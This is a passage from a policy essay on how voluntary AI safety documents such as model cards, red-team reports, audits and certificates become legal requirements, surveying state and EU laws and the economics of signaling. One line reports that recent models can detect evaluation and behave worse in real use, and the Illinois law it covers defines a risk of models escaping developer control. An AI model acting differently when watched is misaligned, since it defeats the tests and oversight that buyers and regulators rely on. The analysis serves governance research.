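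Complying with standards has protected defendants better against punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. In a 2015 forklift case that Hurwitz and Lu cite, a judge rejected punitive damages because the truck met the relevant standards. But Fryc lists exceptions, including a carmaker that followed industry standards while resisting safer designs for economic reasons.

### When a firm's own promises become evidence

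A plaintiff may get further with a document the developer wrote. A firm cannot easily argue that its own safety policy was meant for someone else, or that it didn't know about the risk the policy describes. Hurwitz and Lu expect internal records to be the most concrete standard available in many early AI cases, because the industry has few settled practices.

A false promise can be unlawful even if the product was safe. Consumer-protection laws forbid companies from deceiving customers, and a buyer may sue for breach of warranty if a product doesn't match its description. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), a federal court allowed expert testimony that a company had advertised compliance with a technical standard without testing for it. An AI developer that advertised red-team tests it never ran would be in a similar position. Standards can also help establish what an advertisement means. In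 a consumer suit against Tesla, the parties disagreed about whether the company's marketing implied one of the higher levels on the driving-automation scale.

Courts can also treat a company's violation of its own safety policy as evidence of negligence. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), Massachusetts prosecuted a company after one of its trucks backed into a police officer and killed him. The truck lacked the back-up alarm that company policy required, and the state's highest court held that this violation could be used as evidence. The policy showed that the company knew of the danger and considered an alarm practical, which a plaintiff would otherwise have to prove with experts.

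Plaintiffs have begun to use AI developers' own policies as evidence against them. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. Their amended complaint cites successive versions of OpenAI's published rules for model behavior and alleges that the company weakened the rules on self-harm before his death. If a court accepts this argument, a developer that weakened its policy could be worse off than one that never had a policy, because the old version would show that the developer had once thought the stricter rule feasible.

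The earlier suit against Character.AI, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, could have resolved some of these questions. A mother alleged that the company had failed to build protections for minors into its chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and let the main claims proceed. Press reports in January 2026 described a settlement on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court will rule on the case. Hurwitz and Lu note that such settlements delay clear precedents, even if they prompt companies to change their products.

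Another open question is how courts will treat safeguards that a company adds after it is sued. A plaintiff could cite the new safeguard as proof that it was feasible all along. However, courts often refuse to admit later repairs as evidence of fault, so that companies are not punished for fixing a problem. Because AI products change every few weeks, judges may face this question in almost every case about them.

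A promise does not always create a duty to strangers. In a 2017 case, a federal judge refused to hold the seed company Syngenta to an industry policy it had allegedly undertaken to follow, where the plaintiffs had suffered only financial losses. Courts usually impose a duty only if someone relied on the promise or if breaking it increased the danger. A developer's general statement that it follows best practices is unlikely to meet either condition, but a specific promise to alert parents might.

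Developers can reduce this risk by promising less. A vague policy gives a plaintiff little to quote, and a developer that publishes no policy has no published commitments to break. Some recent state laws restrict the second option by requiring large developers to publish a policy.

### California and New York: disclosing which standards a firm follows

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework for their most capable models. According to Fryc, they must say whether and how far they draw on national standards, international standards and broadly accepted industry best practices. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to say how they "handle" such standards. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its requirement to publish a framework applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers,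 *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

Neither law names NIST or ISO in these clauses, and neither requires a developer to follow any outside standard. Fryc reads the California law as allowing a developer to comply by stating that it follows none. But the developer would have to say so publicly, where a government buyer, an insurer or a plaintiff's lawyer could read it. The five-vendor example showed that weak vendors can stay silent if many buyers don't treat silence as a bad sign. A disclosure law removes that option, but its effect depends on whether those readers act on what they learn.

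### Texas: a defense for firms that follow a framework

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on January 1, 2026. Fryc describes it as giving an affirmative defense to developers and deployers (organizations that use an AI system) that comply with NIST's framework or another recognized one. An affirmative defense lets a defendant escape liability by proving some further fact, even if the accusation is true.

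The Texas defense protects a firm that discovers its own violation, for example through red-teaming or user feedback. An internal review also counts, but only if the firm substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework. A firm that follows the framework but learns of a violation from the attorney general does not seem to qualify. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so the defense does not help a firm against an injured person who sues for negligence.

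Fryc describes bills in three other states, Illinois, Maryland and Vermont, that would offer a broader reward by shielding developers from product-liability suits if they tested and audited their systems in line with industry best practices. To qualify, developers would also have to send the state attorney general a data sheet covering the system's intended uses, training data, known risks and red-team results. The data sheet is close to a model card with a red-team attestation attached. A developer could decline to write one, but it would then lose its protection against suits by injured customers, which could cost far more than preparing the document.

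A safe harbor's value to a firm depends on whether plaintiffs can overcome it. Texas law, for example, presumes that a car meeting federal safety standards was not defective, but in *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021) the state's supreme court allowed a plaintiff to challenge that presumption with evidence that a standard was inadequate. Michigan gave drug makers stronger protection by making federal approval a nearly complete defense. An AI safe harbor like Michigan's would give firms a strong reason to follow the chosen framework but little reason to do more.

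### Colorado: a duty, a defense and a repeal

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required deployers of high-risk AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to run a risk-management program and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In judging whether a program was reasonable, the state would consider the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, along with the deployer's size and the sensitivity of its data.

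The defense was harder to satisfy than the duty. A firm had to discover and correct the violation through user feedback, red-teaming or an internal review. It also had to comply with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with another framework that was at least as strict or that the attorney general had designated. The firm had to prove all this, and the defense applied only to actions by the attorney general. Still, no other state law described here gave the two frameworks such a large role, and a deployer could hardly have planned its compliance without reading them.

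Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, weeks before the act's start date of June 30, as Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) reports. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concerns about overregulation, which also lay behind the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's agreement in May to delay parts of its AI Act. The new Colorado law drops the required risk-management programs and annual impact assessments, which Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, count among the old law's most burdensome requirements.

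The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not mention NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 or any other risk framework. A company that bought an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to prepare for the 2024 act therefore gets no legal credit for it under the new law. Complying with the new law is also no defense to a violation of any other law. Published accounts differ on whether Colorado still refers to the NIST framework. Fryc noted that a state working group had proposed removing the references, but still listed Colorado among the states with statutory requirements.

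Colorado's replacement AI law reflects the contents of model cards more than it does the voluntary frameworks. From January 1, 2027, developers must tell deployers a system's intended uses, the categories of its training data, and its known limitations and risks, and provide instructions for human review. They must also notify deployers of significant updates. Most of this would fit under the headings that Mitchell and colleagues proposed for model cards in 2018. The duty covers only technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it.

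The new law may also make deployers read these documents more carefully. It voids contract terms in which a developer or deployer promises to pay for the other's unlawful discrimination. A bank, for example, can no longer rely on its supplier to cover such a loss, so it has more reason to check the risk before it buys.

Colorado's reversal is a second case, after the federal health-software rule, of a government withdrawing a requirement based on voluntary documents. The Colorado rule never applied, so nobody had time to build a routine around it. Legislators kept the part that gives information to business customers and removed its rules on how companies organize themselves.

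### The EU code for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act relies on voluntary documents more systematically. Under Article 40, a high-risk AI system or general-purpose model that conforms to a "harmonized standard" is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write harmonized standards at the European Commission's request, and the EU then lists them in its Official Journal. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but *Fra.bo* showed that such alternatives can be of little use when they are expensive. Hurwitz and Lu add that the presumption concerns regulators and does not automatically protect a company when an injured person sues it in a national court.

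Standards take years to write, so the Act lets developers of general-purpose models (the large models behind chatbots and many other products) rely on a code of practice until a harmonized standard is ready. The European Commission published the code in July 2025. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all these developers, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models pose "systemic risk". The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model, much like a model card.

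A developer that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gets a recognized way to show compliance with the AI Act. The Commission said in its July 2025 guidelines that it would focus on whether signatories followed the code, and that it might take their commitments into account when setting fines. Developers that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act, but they have to demonstrate this by other means and can expect more requests for information. Both groups face the same maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, which is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

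Most leading Western developers signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Refusing did not exclude Meta from the European market, so the code was not a de facto requirement for a company of its size. A start-up with few lawyers might find it much harder to refuse, since it would have to design its own proof of compliance and persuade the regulator to accept it.

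Neither Meta nor xAI objected to codes in general. Meta later signed the EU's code on marking generated content, but xAI did not. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to begin only in August 2026, a year after their duties took effect. The first decisions against a company that has not signed the code for these models will show the consequences of refusing much better than the list of signatories does.

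### Illinois: compulsory outside audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, goes beyond asking developers to describe their practices by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Carahsoft (2026), a technology reseller. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls them the act's most significant departure from those states' laws.

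The act takes effect in stages. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and paying a fee. From January 1, 2028, it must publish a safety framework, follow it, and have an outsider check that it does. The framework must explain how the developer:

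- incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices;
- decides when a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does about it;
- uses outsiders to assess those risks;
- protects the weights of unreleased models;
- manages the risks of using its own models internally.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

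Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model that covers its intended uses. Large developers must add the results of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The state statute lets developers meet this duty by including the information in a system card or in a model card, which was originally proposed as good practice.

The auditor must be competent in the safety of frontier models, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result. It must let the auditor see unredacted documents, although it can forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any significant departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary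 and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

These rules supply the outside check that the 2023 White House commitments lacked. They also address part of the criticism of AIUC, which sells insurance for the same agents that it tests and certifies. But the act requires auditors to use "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and PwC complained to NTIA that AI had no such standards. Auditors have until 2028 to develop some. They may get early practice from the six companies that promised the White House they would hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026.

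The Illinois act also makes a developer's own promises enforceable. A developer that breaks its framework, or makes a materially misleading statement about following it, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The penalty applies even if nobody is hurt, whereas negligence law requires an injury and treats a broken policy only as evidence. A developer can weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because the auditor only checks whether the developer follows the framework it wrote, a cautious company could make modest promises and pass the audit every year.

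A first penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer covered by the audit rule, which applies only above $500 million a year. If an audit cost $1.5 million, a developer that cared only about fines would skip the first one, pay up to $1 million, and start complying when the maximum rose to $3 million. But a public finding that it had broken a safety law could cost it more than the fine, especially in lost sales to government buyers, and a plaintiff might use the finding as evidence. Injured people cannot sue under the act itself, but they keep their rights under other laws.

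The act may not cover some of the models it was written for. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less, including some that advanced the frontier. A developer can publish a system card for such a model, but Illinois will not require it to.

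A developer may also be able to comply with the Illinois act by following federal rules. The act directs the state agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are at least as strict on incident reporting and outside audits. A developer that declares it will follow a designated document complies with the act to the extent that it follows the document, and violates the act if it doesn't. Because the agency can designate guidance, a federal document that is voluntary everywhere else could become binding in Illinois on any developer that declares it will follow it.

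## Whether a required signal still says anything about safety

Once every developer has to publish a safety document, having one no longer sets a developer apart. The argument that hardening destroys a signal's value has four steps:

1. A voluntary signal is informative because careful firms find it cheaper to send than careless firms do.
2. A requirement makes every firm send it.
3. Firms that send it only because they must will satisfy the wording at the lowest cost.
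4. The signal therefore stops separating careful firms from careless ones.

### Spence's condition

The first step comes from the economist Michael Spence, whose example in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) was education. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but studying costs productive people less effort. A degree can then be good evidence of productivity even if the course taught nothing useful, because less productive people would not find it worth the trouble. Applied to safety signals, the condition is

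c₁ < B < c₂

Here c₁ is what the signal costs a careful firm, c₂ is what it costs a careless one, and B is what a firm gains by sending it.

Suppose a red-team report costs a careful vendor $100,000, because its model needs few repairs to pass, and a careless vendor $600,000. If having a report brings in $300,000 of extra profit, only the careful vendor buys one. If large customers then refuse to deal with vendors that lack a report, the extra profit might rise to $1 million, and both vendors buy one. Buyers can no longer tell the vendors apart by whether they have a report, but the careless vendor has had to repair its model.

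If a lenient tester will pass any model for $20,000, the careless vendor would buy that report for the original $300,000 gain, even without a requirement. So a signal can lose its meaning before it becomes a de facto requirement, if faking it is cheap enough. Becoming a requirement adds to the problem because a larger B makes more expensive fakes worth buying.

### Whether care makes the signal cheaper

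It was doubtful from the start that model cards could distinguish careful firms from careless ones, because a careless firm can write a model card about as easily as a careful one. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes using a language model to write them. Disclosing risks can also hurt a firm more than staying silent. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, point out that capability results help to sell a model, while reported risks could invite lawsuits.

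Test scores look more promising, since a firm cannot simply write itself a good one, but they separate careful firms from careless ones only if care makes the test easier to pass. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked this by combining each model's scores on ordinary capability tests into one number and comparing it with the model's scores on safety benchmarks. MT-Bench, a common test of how well chatbots satisfy users, had a 78.7% correlation with general capability, higher than the 67.5% average correlation among the capability tests themselves. A firm could therefore raise its "alignment" score just by training a bigger model. This matters less to a buyer who worries mainly about accidents, because more capable models may cause fewer of them.

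Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests with the same label, such as refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, often ranked the models differently. In one example from BBQ, a bias test, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may one that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that developers report with a commercial release, so buyers may be learning mostly about the model's reasoning.

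The bias tests may be sound even though their results agree only weakly, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things. Some benchmarks also worked as intended. For example, tests of excessive caution ranked models in nearly the opposite order to tests of refusal.

A badly chosen scoring rule can reward a model that shows no judgment at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of AI agents' behavior as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, gives no direct credit for recognizing safe records. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

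F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With π at 52.7%, that comes to 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models. A vendor that may choose its own benchmark can also pick one that favors its model. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, ranked first of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognizing R-Judge's safe records. AgentHarm's score does not distinguish a model that refuses from one that tries and fails. The two benchmarks measure different behavior, so their rankings need not agree.

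Even well-built safety benchmarks mostly cover known risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% test only risks their designers had defined in advance, and just 36 benchmarks distinguish between degrees of harm. Benchmark scores still shape purchasing guidelines and model cards, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) observes that people rarely audit what the scores measure.

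### What developers put in model cards

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and found that 498 had a model card. This signal is already so common there that a buyer learns next to nothing from the existence of a card.

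The contents vary much more. About three-quarters of the models had fields specific to safety, but many of these contained only a disclaimer, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and described no tests. Only 183 cards used a term connected with harmful bias, the format's original concern, and that count includes cards that mention a risk without measuring it. How detailed a card was depended on who made the model and had no meaningful link to how many people downloaded it, so popular demand does not seem to be improving the cards.

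Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found a similar pattern in 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90% described the model's architecture and performance metrics, but about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, 97 of them for usage information, so even a diligent buyer would struggle to compare them.

These findings fit the third step, since developers do the easy parts and skimp on the rest. But no one required most of these cards to cover safety, so they show what firms write when they can choose. A requirement that specified the tests might produce better cards.

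### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers the larger developers. It awards one point for each of 100 disclosures: 34 about the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use. In the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six reports from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every item independently and agreed on 89.4% of them. Companies could then object or supply more information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

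The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 37 in 2023. Much of the fall could come from changes to the indicators, since 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. The researchers also added four companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place with 14 points. Some like-for-like evidence still points to a decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

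Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests when they released their models, but only four published risk tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model was trained on the answers. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a poor ranking but have little reason to seek an excellent one. If so, these companies behave much as the third step predicts.

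IBM's score of 95 points, the highest in the index's history, reflects how much it discloses, not how safe its models are. Transparency itself is also hard to reduce to one number. xAI scored 14 in the index but about 80% in the evaluation by Mamirov and colleagues, who assessed different models, gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluation and critical risks, and used language models for scoring.

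### Certificates issued without checks

A certificate is weak evidence of safety if the auditor doesn't check the holder. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and promised to recheck them every year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe settled. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) had reported that sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal was easy to get, and dubious sites had the most to gain from it, so Spence's condition failed even though no law required the seal and it had not hardened into a requirement. A rival seal with somewhat stricter rules was a modestly useful sign of a better site.

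In *Delve*, published in March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver alleged that the start-up of the same name, which sells automated compliance, had invented evidence and written auditors' conclusions for them, and that the audit firms had approved the reports without real checks. These allegations are unproven, and the certificates concerned information security, not AI safety. According to *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, the evidence for the allegations included 494 leaked audit reports, and customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for a package of certificates.

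Delve disputes the accusation and says the reports are similar because they use standard templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates could explain identical wording, but not conclusions written before the auditor had tested anything. A low price doesn't prove that an audit was dishonest, because automation can make honest audits cheaper too. If the allegations are true, a careless firm could have bought its signal for less than many firms spend on one engineer for a month. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that the companies that relied on flawed certificates may bear the liability.

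ISO/IEC 42001 certification has the same weakness, because the firm under review hires the auditor. Neither case shows how common empty certificates are, because investigators hear about those that someone exposes, and a buyer who never asks to see the audit work would not notice the rest.

### Raising the floor

A required test can make products safer even if passing it no longer shows which vendors are more careful. Suppose 40 careful vendors each have a 1% yearly chance of a serious failure and 60 careless ones have a 5% chance, for an average of 3.4%. While only the careful vendors have a test report, a buyer who checks for one can choose a careful vendor and face a 1% risk. If every vendor must then pass a real test, and the repairs needed to pass cut the careless vendors' risk to 3%, the average falls to 2.2%. Buyers who checked for reports can no longer identify the careful vendors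 and may be worse off, but buyers who never checked are safer on average.

If the careless vendors can comply by writing a document, their risk stays at 5% and the average stays at 3.4%, but the alert buyer can no longer use the signal to tell careful vendors from careless ones. The case for a requirement therefore depends on whether firms must change their product to comply.

The transparency index offers some evidence that outside pressure raises the minimum that companies disclose. All 13 companies published their rules on permitted and prohibited uses, which regulators and customers expect them to disclose, while disclosure on most other topics varied widely. Eight disclosed how they protect model weights, some in response to the index's requests. In the earlier study of the White House commitments, 11 of 16 signatories had published nothing about protecting weights. The two studies covered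 different sets of companies, and a firm that describes its security has not necessarily improved it.

The fourth step also assumes that buyers look only at whether a document exists. Even when every firm must publish a card, some cards can report better test results than others, just as fuel-economy figures differ between cars. A buyer who reads the results can still rank firms, provided that the firms run the same test and the test measures something relevant.

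### Four signals compared

| Signal | Who checks it | How cheaply a firm can fake it | How soon it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Usually only the firm | Almost free: omit bad results or write vaguely | At the next significant change to the model |
| Red-team attestation | The firm or an outside tester | Cheap if the firm picks an easy test or a lenient tester | At the next significant change, or when someone finds a new attack |
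| Provenance mark | Software, each time someone inspects the file | Hard to forge a signature without a stolen key, but easy to strip one | Not when the model changes, because it describes one file |
| Certificate | An outside auditor, whom the firm pays | The price of an auditor who doesn't look | Slowly if it covers procedures, quickly if it covers a product |

A provenance mark and a management certificate outlast a change of model only because neither describes the model.

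An outside red-team test comes closest to what a buyer wants to know, but it goes out of date quickly. If a developer changes its model every six weeks and commissions a test once a year, the report describes the current version for at most six weeks a year. Many findings will survive a small update, but nobody can be sure which ones without testing again. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit finding may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

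They also grade audits on four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, where auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible. Several authors work for organizations that test or insure AI and could gain business from more audits, but admitting that current audits can establish little does not obviously serve that interest.

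An honest tester can also get a misleading result. Rost notes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behavior, and that access to the weights and training records does not solve this. A firm could therefore pass a strict outside test without cheating and still sell a model that behaves worse in use.

Model cards are the easiest of the four to correct, yet Mamirov and colleagues found that developers rarely issue a new card after a major change to a model. The Energy Department's contract clause requires suppliers to keep their documents current, but a developer that posts a card on a public website often has no such duty to its readers.

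## Whether hardening strengthens incumbents

A requirement can make products safer but also reduce the number of firms selling them. If small vendors cannot afford the test that buyers demand, the vendors already in the market face less competition. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent* that uniform rules have this effect because large companies can absorb the costs more easily.

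The charge that hardening strengthens incumbents combines four claims: fixed costs weigh more on small firms, incumbents write the standards, incumbents reach officials and insurers first, and some conditions suit only developers who run their models as an online service. Each claim needs its own evidence, and one can be true of a signal even if the others are not.

### The same bill for firms of different sizes

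Suppose customers start to demand an outside assessment that costs $200,000. That is 0.02% of sales for a firm that sells $1 billion a year and 10% for a firm that sells $2 million. If both normally keep 15% of sales as profit, the large firm's margin falls to 14.98% and the small firm's to 5%.

Tomei and colleagues cite research in which a 200% increase in compliance costs turns a start-up's 13% operating margin into a 7% loss. The start-up must already have been spending 10% of its sales on compliance for its margin to fall by 20 points. If it had been spending 1%, the same increase would have reduced its margin only to 11%. The example shows how badly rising compliance costs can hurt a small firm, but not that most start-ups would be hurt this much.

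An incumbent can even profit from a cost it also has to pay. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman analyzed this strategy, called "raising rivals' costs", in 1983. Suppose an incumbent sells 1 million software licenses a year and a small rival sells 10,000. The $200,000 assessment adds 20 cents to the incumbent's cost per license and $20 to the rival's. If the rival has to raise its price, and the incumbent can then charge $5 more per license without losing customers, the incumbent earns an extra $5 million by spending $200,000.

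The strategy works only if the small rival was holding down the incumbent's price. If three other large vendors compete for the same customers, none of them can safely add the $5, and the rival's exit changes little for them. A costly requirement can therefore ruin small firms without making any large firm richer, and it can do so even if no one intends it.

### What FedRAMP and CMMC cost

The best published cost figures come from the two federal security programs, not from AI. Cloud providers reported spending between $300,000 and $3.7 million on their first FedRAMP authorization, according to Security Boulevard's *GAO Report Details FedRAMP ATO Challenges and Costs* (2024). In earlier interviews with four providers, described in FedScoop's *Inside what cloud service providers spend to get FedRAMP authorized*, the median was $2.25 million.

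Some of these totals cover more expenses than others. In GAO's *Cloud Security*, a report by Congress's audit office, one provider's figure of about $367,000 covered only its outside assessor. A small business reported $3 million, which included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. Several providers had built their services for commercial customers and had to re-engineer them for the government. The assessor's fee may therefore be a small part of the cost of meeting a requirement.

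FedRAMP has authorized smaller companies as well as giants. Coalfire's *Securealities*, a 2017 report, found that more than 40% of authorized providers had annual revenue below $100 million. But Coalfire was the largest seller of FedRAMP services and had an interest in encouraging applicants. A company with revenue below $100 million can also be much larger than a start-up, and the figure leaves out companies that gave up on authorization.

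The Pentagon estimated that a CMMC Level 2 certificate would cost a small contractor $104,670 over three years, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024). Its estimate for larger contractors was $117,768, as reproduced by Lazarus Alliance, a compliance company. At those rates, a contractor with $2 million in annual sales would spend about 1.7% of them on certification each year, and one with $1 billion about 0.004%. For the simplest level, a yearly self-assessment, the Pentagon expected small firms to pay more than larger ones, nearly $6,000 against about $4,000, DefenseScoop reported, because it assumed that small firms would hire an outside specialist for part of the work.

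The estimates leave out the cost of the security measures themselves, because earlier rules already required contractors to adopt them by the end of 2017. The Pentagon declined to exempt small firms, reasoning that a stolen document does the same damage whether it was taken from a small firm or a large one. That is hard to dispute, but the rule still costs small contractors a far larger share of their income than it costs large ones.

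An AI certificate may cost much less than a FedRAMP authorization or much more than a CMMC certification. Either way, the cost is likely to recur, as it does with AIUC-1's repeated audits and tests.

### Concentration after Europe's privacy law

The EU began enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on May 25, 2018, which let researchers study how a whole industry reacted to a new compliance burden. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites through that year. They visited each site as if from France and recorded which outside suppliers it used for advertising, hosting, audience measurement and similar services.

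One week after enforcement began, the number of links between websites and suppliers had fallen by 15%. Market concentration, which measures how much a few suppliers dominate, had risen by 17% because websites were more likely to keep their largest suppliers. Services owned by Google and Facebook drove the increase.

By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared in the market as a whole, but in advertising, concentration was still 6.3% above its old level after an initial jump of 25.3%. R Street Institute cites the 17% as evidence of immediate consolidation, which is accurate for the first week but is weak evidence of lasting harm. The recovery is also hard to interpret, because websites had been adding suppliers for years before the law and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to show what would have happened without it. Regulators also issued few fines in 2018, so some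 websites may have gone back to small suppliers once a fine seemed unlikely.

This study is closely relevant to hardening because the websites, not the regulators, dropped the small suppliers. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a website may prefer a large supplier because that supplier has a better product or seems less likely to cause legal trouble. A hospital worried about liability for an AI tool could also choose a large supplier, even if a start-up's tool had passed the same tests.

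Other studies mostly found similar effects. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, tracked more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found higher concentration among web suppliers. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), Frey and Presidente estimated that the law cut the profits of firms operating in the EU by 8% on average. Among information-technology firms, they estimated that profits fell by 4.6% at large firms and about 12% at small ones, according to Tech Monitor. Yun (2024), in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, reviewed 31 studies and concluded that the law had modestly improved privacy while increasing concentration and discouraging start-ups.

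The estimates for mobile apps are more disputed. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* summarizes a study of Google's app store, which found that the arrival of new apps fell by 47% after the law. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, so the law also deterred apps that people would have wanted. But researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that an early version of the study had no control group and probably overestimated how many existing apps the law had driven out. The lack of a control group would also weaken the estimate for new apps.

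By contrast, Yang (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, estimated that the GDPR reduced concentration in social media between 2015 and 2020 and affected large companies more strongly, although the effect became very weak after 2020. Because a privacy law restricts how the largest data collectors can use their data, it may hold back a social network while helping an advertising supplier.

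The GDPR is also harsher on companies than most AI signals are. Unlike a demand for a model card, it carries fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue and changes how firms may use data.

### Who writes the standards

Large companies have a strong position in some of the bodies that write AI standards. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid*, reports that C2PA's founders included Intel and Microsoft, and that Google joined later. Other standards come from a wider mix of organizations. National standards bodies vote on ISO/IEC 42001, though company employees sit on many of their committees. A government agency, NIST, wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, and a start-up wrote AIUC-1.

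Large firms have more influence over standards than formal membership shows. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, note that big companies often employ specialists who work only on standards. These specialists can respond to every proposal and submit many of their own, while a ten-person company may not be able to spare anyone for a meeting. Mueller and Yoo favor private standards for AI but accept that a large firm may try to shape a standard to raise its smaller rivals' costs.

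Two U.S. Supreme Court cases show how firms have done this. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market, but Hydrolevel, a newcomer, sold a version with a time delay and won over an important customer. A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice chairman of the engineering society's committee on heating boilers. He and the committee's chairman helped draft a question to the society about time delays, and the chairman then wrote the reply. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the society's code, which most states had made law.

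The Court held the society liable under antitrust law for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though the society gained nothing. The ruling gave standards bodies a reason to watch their committees, but by then Hydrolevel had gone out of business.

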